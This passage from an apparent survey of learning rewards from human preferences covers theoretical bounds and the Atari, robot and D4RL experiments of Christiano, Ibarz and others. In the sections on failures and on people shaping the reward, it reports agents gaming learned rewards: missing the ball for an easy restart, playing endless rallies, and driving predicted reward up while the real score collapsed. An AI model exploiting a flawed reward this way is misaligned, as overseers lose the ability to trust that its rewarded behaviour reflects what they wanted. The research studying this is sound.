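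The algorithm behind this bound may also be too slow to run. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version for the case where the score is a sum over steps and some policy can reach every direction in feature space to at least a degree ω. Its shortfall grows as $N^{2/3}/\omega$, so halving ω requires eight times as many episodes for the same average shortfall. The guarantee therefore requires more episodes when even the best policy for reaching the rewarded states seldom reaches them.

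### Learning from comparisons of whole episodes

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove what they believe to be the first bound on cumulative shortfall for learning from preferences. Their algorithm maintains probability distributions over the rewards and over how actions change the state. In each round it draws two models of the task from these distributions, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies once and asks which trajectory is better. It then assigns credit by Bayesian linear regression, predicting the preference from the differences between the two trajectories in how often they visited each state-action pair.

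The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a labeller who judges by the sum of rewards, and a probability of preference that increases linearly with the difference in return. This linearity makes small differences in return hard to detect in long episodes. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the returns of two episodes of $H$ steps can differ by up to $H$, and the probability must stay between 0 and 1 for all such differences. With 100 steps, a difference of one point can therefore change the probability by at most half a percentage point. Measuring that change to within half its size takes 40,000 repetitions of the same comparison, and the number of repetitions grows with the square of $H$.

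The guarantee of Novoseller and colleagues is asymptotic, so it applies to very long runs and doesn't establish a level of performance after a given number of comparisons. They also point out that both trajectories in a pair add to the shortfall, but only the differences between them provide information about the rewards, a difficulty that doesn't arise when learning from total rewards.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, give bounds for finite runs. They use the Bradley-Terry model and score each trajectory by a weighted sum of $d$ known features, which may describe the trajectory as a whole. The best policy may then depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far. When the learner knows how actions change the state, the shortfall after $T$ comparisons is at most $SHd\sqrt T$. When it doesn't, the bound is

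$$\left(\sqrt d + H^2 + S\right)\sqrt{dT} + \sqrt{SATH}.$$

With one feature for each of the 200 state-action pairs in the example, the bound is about $1{,}000{,}000\sqrt T$ for a learner with that knowledge and $142{,}000\sqrt T$ for one without it. Knowing more can't make the task harder, so the first figure is larger because of how the bounds were proved and which factors the figures leave out. One of these factors, κ, can rise steeply with trajectory length because longer trajectories can have larger scores.

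### Whether comparisons cost more than rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, argue that preferences need little or no extra experience in the environment. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They place an interface between the labeller and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface works as follows:

1. It starts with a family of possible reward functions that contains the true one.
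2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether the functions still in the family nearly agree on it, measured against a fixed reference trajectory.
3. If they agree, the interface returns that reward without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, labellers compare the trajectory with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward and removes the functions that no longer fit.

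With Wang and colleagues' method for learning rewards from comparisons, an algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards needs exactly as many episodes as it would with the true rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how complex the family of reward functions is and on the accuracy required, and doesn't grow with the amount of experience. Wang and colleagues compare this with two simpler schemes. If people are asked about every sample, the number of comparisons grows with the amount of experience. Learning the whole reward function first requires exploration at least as hard as the original task, unless good data already exist.

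For a finite task and comparisons of single state-action pairs, the bounds are $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons. Here ε is the allowed gap to the best return, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that maps reward differences to preference probabilities. In the example, with a gap of 10 points out of a possible 100, the bounds are 2 million episodes and, for a Bradley-Terry labeller with β = 1, about 100 million comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human labels for an Atari game.

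When whole trajectories are compared, the algorithm behind the interface must learn from a single reward per trajectory. The reduction therefore removes the extra experience that comparisons would need relative to totals, but not the extra experience that totals need relative to step rewards. In addition, α shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. For 100 steps and β = 1, the factor $1/\alpha^2$ is about $10^{87}$. The labeller almost always prefers the better trajectory whether the returns are 50 or 60 points apart, so the share of wins doesn't show how large the gap is. A less consistent labeller, with β = 0.01, reduces the factor to about 260,000. These figures are for the worst case, and comparing trajectories with similar returns would avoid much of the loss.

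Wang and colleagues also adapt a specific learning algorithm to comparisons instead of using the interface. The bound then grows linearly rather than cubically with the complexity of the reward functions, but it still depends on the slope α. Ranking several trajectories at once would in theory reduce the number of questions further, but their calculation assumes that a person ranks repeated copies of the same items independently, which they doubt.

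### Preferences that no reward can express

All these bounds, except the most general results of Wang and colleagues, assume that the labels reflect an underlying score. Some preferences fit no such score. For example, a judge might prefer a high-walking robot to a fast one, a fast one to a stable one, and a stable one to a high-walking one. For such preferences, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and show that algorithms for two-player games can find it.

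Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, study such preferences over long or unlimited horizons. In their model, a Markov decision contest, preferences are between two single steps, each a state and an action, and a policy's performance is averaged over the long run. They prove that a policy that looks only at the current state can be as good as any policy that remembers the whole past, as long as every fixed policy eventually settles into one recurring set of states. They also show that a modestly sized linear program finds the best policy. For the example with 50 states and 4 actions, the program needs 251 variables, although the task has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies.

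For larger tasks, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose an iterative algorithm whose distance from the best policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. $K$ is the number of rounds of improvement, not human comparisons, and each round requires an exact evaluation of the current policy. The bound also grows with the time policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour, so tasks where this takes longer need more rounds.

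Preferences between single steps avoid the problem of assigning credit within a segment. An experiment by Colaço Carr and colleagues gives an idea of how much this helps. They compared their method, which uses such preferences, with Self-Play Preference Optimization, an earlier algorithm that receives a preference only at the end of an episode and spreads it evenly over the steps. Both learned from preferences computed from the known task reward, in simulated robot tasks with a default length of 2,048 steps. A version of the new method learned significantly faster in 7 of 11 standard tasks and slower in one. Performance fell in most tasks as they averaged the preference signal over longer stretches. The new method was again faster in 7 tasks and slower in one when a model trained on 100,000 synthetic comparisons supplied the preferences, but that is far more labels than the human experiments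 used.

### Networks, real labellers and unreachable rewards

The bounds depend on the number of states and actions, the number of features, or a general measure of complexity called the eluder dimension. This is roughly the number of times a learner can be badly wrong before it has pinned down the function. For weighted sums of $d$ features, it is about $d$. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table, and the interface of Wang and colleagues would require keeping track of every neural network that fits the labels, which nobody can do. The three-network ensemble of Christiano and colleagues is a rough substitute for this. The bounds also cover the worst task of a given size, whereas a network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. This is one reason 700 labels can be enough for a simulated robot when the bounds are in the millions.

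Every score-based proof also needs the labeller to follow a known rule. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve linking rewards to choices is unknown, the labels may not identify the best policy even when only two candidates remain. A labeller who presses the wrong key 10 per cent of the time still fits their theory if the rate is known. A labeller who judges a segment mostly by how it ends doesn't fit the assumption of Novoseller and colleagues that preferences depend on the sum of a segment's rewards. The trajectory features of Pacchiano and colleagues can represent such a labeller, but only if somebody included the right feature in advance.

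The algorithms with these guarantees explore deliberately, either by adding a bonus for states the agent has seldom visited or by acting on randomly drawn guesses about the task. Plain policy-gradient methods, the kind that Christiano and colleagues used, have no such guarantee. Efroni and colleagues note that the number of episodes these methods need can grow exponentially with $H$ when exploration is hard. For example, if the only reward follows 100 correct presses in a row, random pressing finds it about once in $10^{30}$ episodes, and until then every comparison is a tie. Efroni and colleagues conjecture that an exploration bonus would fix this for policy gradients. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) analyses policy-gradient algorithms with added exploration, and attributes how little human feedback they need to the efficient reward-learning procedure.

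## Experiments with hidden rewards in Atari games and simulated robots

The theory gives little guidance on what a neural network can learn from a few thousand labels. Researchers have studied that question mainly on tasks whose reward they already know.

### A known reward that the agent cannot see

The experimenter hides the reward of a standard task, such as the score in an Atari game, from the agent. A synthetic labeller uses the hidden reward to compare segments, and the experimenter uses it to measure the trained agent's return. Synthetic answers are free and immediate, so the experimenter can repeat a run with different numbers of labels. An agent trained on the true reward provides the baseline.

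Atari games show the score on the screen, so Christiano and colleagues covered it in black to keep the reward hidden. They also blanked out the speedometer in the racing game Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider. In the robot tasks, they dropped the usual penalty for large torques because a person watching a video can't see torques.

Experiments with a synthetic labeller show how many labels a method needs when the labeller never makes a mistake, and how much return the agent loses by learning from labels instead of rewards. They don't test how people judge, because the synthetic labeller is built to judge by the sum of rewards, as the method assumes. When real people do the labelling, the experimenter still scores the agent on the game's own reward, so an agent can do exactly what its labellers wanted and get a low score.

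Learned rewards can outperform the baseline, but preference-based reward learning isn't needed for a task with a known reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore also trained a few behaviours that had no reward function. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The only way to check such a behaviour is to watch the robot.

### Eight robot tasks

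Christiano and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The robots had to move right as fast as possible, balance a pendulum or reach for a target. The rewards for these tasks depended on distances, positions and velocities, so an agent trained on the true reward got useful feedback at every step.

With 700 human labels per task, the agents nearly matched the mean performance of agents trained on the true reward. Learned rewards made training less stable and its results more variable. Christiano and colleagues ran the human-labelled version of each task only once, against five runs for the others, so the evidence on variability comes mostly from synthetic labels. The true rewards were neither sparse nor delayed, so the instability must have other causes. One likely cause is that the reward model changes during training, so the policy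 has to keep adapting to it. Another is that a preference between segments doesn't show which steps deserve the credit, a problem that affects dense rewards too.

Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did significantly better. The instructions told people to prefer segments in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful to the agent.

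With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents given the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model assigns positive reward to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. This is the error described earlier, in which the corridor gains reward because it leads to the door, but here it may have helped. The published version of their paper adds that small changes in the relative scale of rewards, or the bonus that the algorithm gives for varied actions, could also explain the result. No experiment tested which explanation was right.

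### Seven Atari games

The Atari results were more mixed. With synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to the true-reward baseline in BeamRider and Pong, even with only 3,300 labels. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they learned more slowly but ended near the baseline. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never matched it.

The 5,500 human labels per game worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human labels may have done worse because people make mistakes, because contractors working on the same run disagree, or because contractors work uneven hours, which can concentrate their labels on a narrow part of the game.

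In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colour. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues thought that clips of one or two seconds may be too confusing to judge. In Enduro, the agent did better with human labels than with the true reward. It earns points by passing other cars, which random driving rarely achieves, so their algorithm struggled even when trained on the real score. Synthetic labels, which were based on that score, had the same problem. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, which the agent could learn from.

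None of the seven games had rewards sparse enough for ties to make up a large majority of the labels, so these results provide little evidence about games where nearly every comparison is a tie.

### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method's components, using 700 synthetic labels for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. In one test, run only on the robot tasks, they replaced segments with single steps. Comparing single steps leaves no doubt about which step led to the preference, yet performance dropped sharply, and they judged that matching the original results would take many more comparisons.

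In another test, the labeller reported the total reward of a segment, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Although totals carry more information in the button model, comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks. This is probably because the size of rewards varies widely between situations, which makes exact totals hard to predict, while a model trained on comparisons only has to rank segments correctly. In the Atari games, where Christiano and colleagues reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

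Collecting all the labels at the start of training hurt the results most strikingly, because the reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

### Nine games, with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues tested games with sparser rewards a year later. They kept six of the seven Atari games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid an enemy to collect a key, which gives the first points. Random play almost never gets that far.

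They also changed the learning algorithm, from policy gradients to one that learns an action-value function. And they gave some agents demonstrations by an expert game tester, between three and nine episodes per game. These agents first learned to imitate the tester and then trained on the learned reward, with the demonstrations kept permanently in memory. The experiment compared four set-ups:

- imitation of the demonstrations alone;
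- preferences alone;
- demonstrations and preferences;
- demonstrations and preferences, plus labels generated automatically from the demonstrations.

The system created automatic labels by pairing each early segment of the agent's play with a random segment of the tester's play and recording the tester's as better. The 500 comparisons at the start produced 1,000 extra labels this way. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels in total.

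In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained only on preferences made no progress. In Hero, extra labels did not help without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Just a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, made a significant difference, and demonstrations usually halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the tester drove worse than every trained agent.

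Combining preferences with imitation beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, where preferences made the agent much worse unless it also had the automatic labels. Those labels helped in the three exploration-heavy games. In such games, most segments from the tester, like those from the agent, contain no points, so a labeller who followed the score would have called many pairs of the two a tie. The automatic labels favour the tester anyway, which raises the learned reward for steps on the way to the points and gives the agent an earlier signal.

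The agents with automatic labels can also be set beside agents that had the same demonstrations and the true reward:

| Game | Tester's average score | Agent with true reward | Agent with learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 | 122% |
| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 | n/a |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 5,170 | 4,100 | 79% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 | 65% |
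| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 21,800 | 14,000 | 64% |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 | 62% |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 | 33% |
| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 | 27% |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 | 4% |

Once demonstrations had shown the agent where the points were, sparse reward did not predict how much it lost by learning from labels. The largest loss was in Seaquest, not in either of the two sparsest games. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine that must surface for air, and the agent never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the set-up, which turned the game into one continuous episode with a small penalty for each game lost, so the agent could more than make up for the penalty by shooting enemies for longer. They add that preferences failed to convey how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. As in the example of the coin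 and the door, a perfect labeller's choices reveal the order of rewards more easily than their size.

Ibarz and colleagues caution that this comparison favours the true-reward agent, which receives its reward on every step. A fairer comparison would give it the reward on only 1 per cent of steps, roughly the share that labellers judge, and they expect it would then perform very poorly.

### Failing to explore and failing to infer the reward

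An agent trained on synthetic labels can do badly because the reward model doesn't fit the labels or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, it can also do badly because the person labelling makes mistakes or wants something other than points.

In Enduro, one agent failed to find the reward. Christiano and colleagues trained it with a policy-gradient algorithm and synthetic labels, and it scored 0 with either 3,300 or 5,500 labels. Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm with similar numbers of synthetic labels and no demonstrations, and their agent scored 1,400 and 1,600. The policy-gradient algorithm also struggled with the true reward, so a wrongly inferred reward can't be the main problem. But changing the algorithm doesn't always help, because in Beamrider Christiano and colleagues' agent scored 10,000 and Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored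 3,000 to 4,000.

The results for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are harder to interpret. Earlier work had found it very hard to do well in either game without demonstrations, even with the true reward, so poor exploration is enough to explain the lack of progress. But poor exploration also prevents the reward model from learning, because an agent that never scores produces only segments that tie when compared. Demonstrations fix both problems by leading the agent to points and giving the labeller segments that contain them, so the experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

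The reward model's loss isn't a reliable guide to the agent's performance either. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed close to the minimum, but with so many ties, a model that gives every step the same reward would also come close. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent drove well. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with speed, so the synthetic labeller preferred one of two nearly identical segments because of a one-point difference. The reward model ignored these small differences and learned the important events, such as crashes.

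Ibarz and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions with the true reward, summed over 25 steps and over 1,000 steps, for successfully trained agents. With synthetic labels, the two generally agreed, even in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are sparse. They agreed more closely over 1,000 steps. The labels were enough for the model to learn a sparse reward reasonably well, as long as the agent's experience included that reward.

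This agreement did not hold when the policy changed. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than agents whose reward model was still learning, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed, because it was maximising a reward that was wrong in places the old agent had not visited. Ibarz and colleagues attribute such errors to the looser agreement between predicted and true reward over short stretches, which an agent can exploit in games where the exact timing of a reward matters. The failure is a practical result of the difficulty of assigning credit within a segment. When the reward model continued to learn, new labels corrected the errors, and they found persistent exploitation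 only with frozen models.

### When people shape the reward

Ibarz and colleagues also collected labels from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. These human labels did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

These contractors shaped the reward, although they too could judge only what they saw. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised the character's deaths, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. This makes sense when points are rare and deaths are common, because most of the informative labels then concern dying, and an agent that stands still doesn't die. In Pong and Breakout people prioritised hitting the ball, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by missing it, because the restart offered an easy hit.

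Labellers also preferred segments in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues expected this to help in games that are hard to explore, but it created what they call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour for the reward it had learned to expect. Rewarding progress worked in Enduro, plausibly because passing a car is itself worth points, so the agent gains nothing by stopping short. Progress towards a distant key has no value unless the agent collects it. Potential shaping would penalise the agent for moving away again, but a person who simply prefers segments that show progress does not.

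The contractors also mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of the comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues gave the synthetic labeller similar error rates, performance hardly changed in most games but fell in Montezuma's Revenge. Errors do more damage when rewards are sparse. Suppose 2 per cent of 6,800 comparisons are informative and a person accidentally picks a side in 5 per cent of the ties. The data then contain about 136 real preferences and about 330 accidental ones. The accidental ones are random and partly cancel out, but they still make the real preferences harder to detect.

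### Simulated labellers who skip, tie and err

A labeller who is always right is unrealistic, and paying people to label every experiment is expensive. As a compromise, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark with several synthetic labellers, each imperfect in one way. One chooses randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. Another gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. A short-sighted one discounts earlier rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so in a 25-step segment the first step counts 8 per cent as much as the last. A fourth skips a comparison if neither segment earns enough reward, and a fifth calls two segments equal if their total rewards are close.

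The thresholds for skipping and for ties depend on the agent's average return. For example, an agent with an average return of 400 over 1,000 steps earns an average of 20 per 50-step segment, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 2. The fourth labeller skips a pair if both segments have returns below 2, and the fifth calls it a tie if their returns differ by less than 2.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm, ten times each. They measured performance as a share of what the same kind of agent achieved with the true reward. On the hardest walking task, which used a four-legged robot, labellers who skipped or declared ties were more useful than the one who always picked the better segment. Wrong labels often hurt performance badly, and softening the labels to allow for random answers barely helped.

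Lee and colleagues used dense rewards in the benchmark because sparse rewards add the problem of exploration, and they left sparse rewards for future work. They also had every agent, including the baselines, start by practising to reach as many different states as possible, with no task reward. The results therefore show how well a method infers rewards when exploration is less of a problem.

Their labellers would also need changes before they could handle a sparse task. The perfect labeller cannot answer "equal". This hardly matters with dense rewards, because two segments almost never have exactly the same return, but in a sparse task it would turn every tie into an arbitrary preference. The labeller designed to declare ties does so only when the difference in return is below a threshold based on the agent's average return. At the start of training, an agent that has never succeeded has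 an average return of zero, so the threshold is also zero. No difference can be smaller than that, so this labeller would give arbitrary preferences too. Christiano and colleagues' synthetic labeller called such pairs equal, which gave the reward model cleaner data.

### Benchmarks that barely need a reward

A high return shows that the learned reward is good only if a bad reward would have led to a low return. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this condition for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They used D4RL, a widely used collection of such recordings. In each data set, they replaced every reward with either zero or the data set's average reward, then trained a policy as usual. Neither replacement contains any information about which behaviour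 is better.

The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs. "Medium" and "expert" in the names of the robot tasks describe the skill of the policy that produced the data. The data for the two mazes show an agent travelling to random goals.

| Data set | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
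| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the medium HalfCheetah data, an agent with no information about the task reached 97 per cent of the return of an agent trained with the true reward. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the learning algorithm, which copies the recorded behaviour when all rewards are zero. Copying is enough if that behaviour is already good. The maze data include travel in every direction, so the agent needs a reward to know which parts to copy.

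Only 5 of the 17 data sets passed Shin and colleagues' test for usefulness, which required an uninformative reward to cause a substantial loss in performance. They conclude that expert data make a reward unnecessary, but their results on expert data are weaker evidence for dispensing with the reward than their results on medium data. On expert HalfCheetah data, the agent with the true reward scored 468, about a ninth of its score on medium data, so the two rewards tied because both agents did badly. They also cite a 2020 study by Freire and colleagues, which found a similar weakness in ordinary benchmarks, where giving the agent +1 or −1 at every step was often sufficient. This is one reason to remove early endings from episodes, as Christiano and colleagues did.

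On the five useful data sets, learning from preferences worked. With 15 synthetic comparisons, the agent came close to its performance with the true reward in the small maze, but not in the medium maze. Shin and colleagues suspect that comparing segments suits such tasks poorly because the destination matters more than the route. In a robot kitchen, an agent trained on one set of learned rewards scored 59 per cent higher than the agent trained on the true reward, but the latter scored only 0.3, so the gain is small in absolute terms.

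These findings matter for newer results because researchers still use D4RL. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports on six of its walking and running tasks. Four of them appear in Shin and colleagues' table, where the measured loss from using an uninformative reward was below 12 per cent for each. A good score on those four could therefore come from the data rather than the reward model. However, Shin and colleagues reported these figures for one algorithm, and another may depend more on the reward. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) also use D4RL, but they measure how well the reward model predicts preferences separately from how well the policy performs. Their method predicted preferences at least as well as its rivals, while its policies were only competitive. If many of the tasks barely need a reward, better predictions could do little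 to improve the policy.

*PrefMoE* also includes two tasks with sparse rewards, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze and gets a binary reward for reaching the goal. Crowd workers label the segments for these mazes, and they can prefer one in which the robot walks towards the goal long before it arrives. A synthetic labeller applying the binary reward to the same segments would label most pairs as ties. With human labels, the agent may therefore learn from a much denser reward than the sparse one used to score it.

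## Experiments on choosing more informative comparisons

When 1 per cent of segments contain a rewarded event, about 98 per cent of random pairs are ties. Some researchers have tried to lower that share by making the agent's behaviour more varied or picking pairs more carefully, and others have tried to learn more from each answer. Nearly all of these researchers used tasks that reward partial progress, such as moving a robot arm closer to a handle, so their results are only indirect evidence about rare rewards.

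### Exploring before the first question

An untrained agent moves almost at random, so a labeller has little basis for preferring one segment of its movement to another. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lets the agent practise for 10,000 steps before a labeller compares any segments. During practice, the agent's only reward is for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is the logarithm of the distance from the current state to one of its nearest neighbours among all the states visited so far.

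Suppose practice in the key-to-door task raised the share of segments that show the door opening from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Then 700 random pairs would yield about 66 informative labels instead of one or two. But the practice reward has nothing to do with doors, so practice helps only if the agent happens to open the door while trying unfamiliar things.

Lee and colleagues also had the agent keep and learn from all its old steps, whereas Christiano and colleagues' agents learned only from recent behaviour. The system recalculates the rewards for the old steps whenever the reward model changes.

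With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents matched agents trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own true-reward baseline, even with 2,100 labels. The new agents also matched the true-reward baseline in six robot-arm tasks. When one of the researchers gave the labels, Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017.

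On the four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards improved performance considerably, and practice improved it further. Practice also helped the older method on two of the three walking and running tasks. Practice both teaches the agent to move and produces better segments to label, and Lee and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

### Exploring while the labels come in

Practice stops when labelling starts. *UBP2* instead keeps the agent exploring until the labels run out. Its agent learns a model of how actions change the state, and before each action it simulates many possible plans. It scores a plan of $L$ steps as

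$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\left(\bar r_t + \lambda_r u^r_t + \lambda_d u^d_t\right) + \gamma^L\left(\bar q_L + \lambda_q u^q_L\right),$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\bar q_L$ the predicted value of everything after the plan ends. The $u$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the next state and the value, based on how much several networks disagree. The λ weights adjust automatically. The agent takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again.

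The uncertainty terms matter most when rewards are rare. Before the agent has opened the door, every plan has about the same predicted reward, so only uncertainty distinguishes them. The plans are short, though. In one test, performance improved as plan length grew from 7 to 11 steps, but even with 11-step plans, the agent would still need the value term to estimate the worth of a key 200 steps from the door.

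The experiments covered ten robot-arm tasks with simulated labels. The method reached an average success rate of 76.1 per cent, against 62.6 per cent for the same system without any uncertainty terms and without its method of choosing pairs. These figures average over the whole of training, so they reward learning early as well as ending well. Removing parts of the method shows where the gain came from:

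| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without the reward-uncertainty term | 75.5% |
| Without the value-uncertainty term | 74.3% |
| Without the next-state uncertainty term | 69.8% |
| All three terms, without the new way of choosing pairs | 69.3% |
| None of these | 62.6% |

About half of the gain came from exploration and half from choosing pairs, although no run tested the new way of choosing pairs on its own. Uncertainty about the next state contributed far more than uncertainty about the reward, and labels can reduce only the uncertainty about the reward. Most of the exploration benefit therefore seems to come from learning how the environment works. The smaller differences are weak evidence because the ablations used five runs per task and results varied widely between runs.

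### Choosing which pairs to show

A system can search its recorded behaviour for the pairs of clips about which its reward model is least certain. Lee and colleagues tried choosing pairs on which several networks disagreed, and pairs for which the predicted probability of either clip being preferred was closest to 50 per cent. Both methods beat choosing pairs at random on the four-legged robot, but neither helped on the two easier tasks.

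The pairs a system is most uncertain about can be bad ones to ask about, because people are more likely to judge them wrongly. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, proved that selecting by disagreement favours segments with nearly equal returns, because the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest there. Suppose the networks' estimates of the difference between two segments' returns are typically off by 1 either way. If the true difference is 0, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first segment ranges from 27 to 73 per cent. If the true difference is 4, it ranges only from 95 to 99 per cent. The system therefore selects the pair with equal returns.

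The proof assumes that the networks' errors are equally large for every segment. This may not hold for a rare event that no labeller has judged, on which the networks might disagree more than usual. Selecting pairs near 50 per cent has a worse problem with sparse rewards. Two segments in which nothing happens have a predicted probability of 50 per cent even when the reward model is perfect, so the system would keep selecting them. In *UBP2*, this rule produced an average success rate of 0.1 per cent on a robot-arm task, opening a door. The method's own rule selects pairs with high predicted reward as well as high uncertainty, which favours segments likely to contain something good. But it needs a reward model that can already partly distinguish good segments from bad ones.

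Mu and colleagues instead make the segments themselves more different. Before labelling starts, the agent learns a range of skills, such as different ways of moving, without any task reward. Each skill has a code that the policy receives as an extra input, and training rewards the agent when its behaviour reveals which code it was given. A separate network then predicts the return of each skill under the current reward model. For segments produced by skills $z_0$ and $z_1$, the system scores the pair as

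$$\bigl(1+|\hat R(z_0)-\hat R(z_1)|\bigr)\,\bigl(1+V\bigr),$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted return of a skill and $V$ the disagreement between the networks about which segment the labeller will prefer. Both quantities run from 0 to 1, so a pair scores highest when its skills differ in return and the networks disagree about it.

To test this, Mu and colleagues used a synthetic labeller that answers at random when two returns differ by less than a threshold, which was at most 30 per cent of the recent average return. Selecting pairs by skill let the labeller tell apart 46 per cent of them for a running two-legged robot, up from 24 per cent, and 48 per cent for a cheetah-like one, up from 33 per cent. For the four-legged robot, the share rose only from 36 to 38 per cent for walking and from 25 to 29 per cent for running.

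The comparison favours the method in two ways. First, the simulated labeller decides whether it can tell two segments apart by comparing the returns of the whole trajectories they come from, and the method's score uses a prediction of almost the same quantity. A person who sees only the segments may find different pairs confusing. Second, the method's agents practised their skills for 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps, compared with 9,000 for the *PEBBLE* agents.

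In a test on the running four-legged robot, learning skills in advance improved performance substantially however the system chose pairs. Choosing pairs by skill improved it further, so the longer practice cannot explain the whole gain. Avoiding the labeller's mistakes cannot explain the whole gain either, since the method also learned faster with a perfect labeller. In a sparse task, at least one skill would still need to reach the event, because otherwise all skills would have the same return.

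### Ranked lists

A system can also reuse answers to infer comparisons that the labeller never made. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) does this by arranging segments in a ranked list. The labeller compares each new segment with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until the segment has a place. A segment that ties with another joins its group. The labeller answers only "better", "worse" or "equal", but a segment's place in the list also implies how it compares with many others. For example, if C beats B and B beats A, then C must also beat A, provided the labeller is consistent.

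By default, Choi and colleagues start a new list after every 100 answers. With 500 answers, their method covers about 237 segments and produces nearly 5,700 pairs, whereas ordinary labelling covers 1,000 segments and produces 500 pairs. The extra pairs follow logically from the answers, so they are not new judgements. They are useful because they link segments to one another. If the labeller only compares A with B and C with D, the answers don't show how A ranks against C.

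Choi and colleagues also replaced the Bradley-Terry formula. They kept all rewards positive and took the predicted probability of preferring a segment to be its partial return divided by the sum of both partial returns. This widens the gaps in reward between the best segments. The table shows success rates on three robot-arm tasks with 500 synthetic labels, averaged over six runs:

| Training data and formula | Close a box | Turn a dial | Pull a lever |
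|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, Bradley-Terry | 10% | 50% | 51% |
| Lists, Bradley-Terry | 23% | 66% | 58% |
| Separate pairs, new formula | 11% | 77% | 70% |
| Lists, new formula | 52% | 79% | 96% |
| True reward | 93% | 75% | 98% |

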